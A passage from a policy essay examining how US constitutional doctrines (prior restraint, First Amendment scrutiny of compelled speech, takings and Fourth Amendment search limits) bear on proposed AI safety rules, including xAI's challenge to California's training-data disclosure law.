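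They also discuss "prior restraint", which means government control of speech before anyone hears it. Requiring a licence to release a model might count, and secrecy orders for research almost certainly would. The prior-restraint argument against a floor is weaker, because a floor lets companies release models and publish research.

The argument might have some force if officials had to approve an agent's access to the live internet. Mark and Scher list four protections that help a licensing system survive: clear criteria, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A drafter could easily include all four.

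The duty to test is more open to legal challenge than the minimum safeguards. Critics could say that compulsory tests push companies to change what their models write, and a test about biological weapons concerns a particular subject. If a court applied its strictest standard, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly written law. Mark and Scher think national security could be that reason, but they expect courts to be more sceptical of speculative risks.

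Compulsory reports raise a different problem, because the government is making a company speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts may apply:

- **Strict scrutiny**, which few laws survive, is the usual starting point when a law dictates what someone must say.
- An intermediate standard for commercial speech asks whether the law directly serves a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary.
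- The most lenient standard covers factual, uncontroversial information about a company's products or services.

xAI is also testing these standards in a challenge to a California law that requires summaries of training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law and applied the intermediate standard, but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad decision for the company could also affect the state laws on frontier models.

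Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to give their views on risks to children. In November, it let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the requirement to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

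The minimum safeguards can mostly follow that advice. "The machine was online from 8 to 19 July" is a fact, while "the risk to the public was acceptable" is a judgment. Sending reports only to the regulator and the victim is probably also safer than requiring publication.

xAI has raised a trade-secrets argument as well. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the company says that forced disclosure violates the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Inspections on the developer's premises, with a right of appeal before anything becomes public, would weaken that claim.

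Unannounced inspections could face a challenge under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. In 1978, the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. Rules setting minimum safeguards should therefore let the regulator get a warrant quickly, without warning the company, and require the company to preserve its logs in the meantime.
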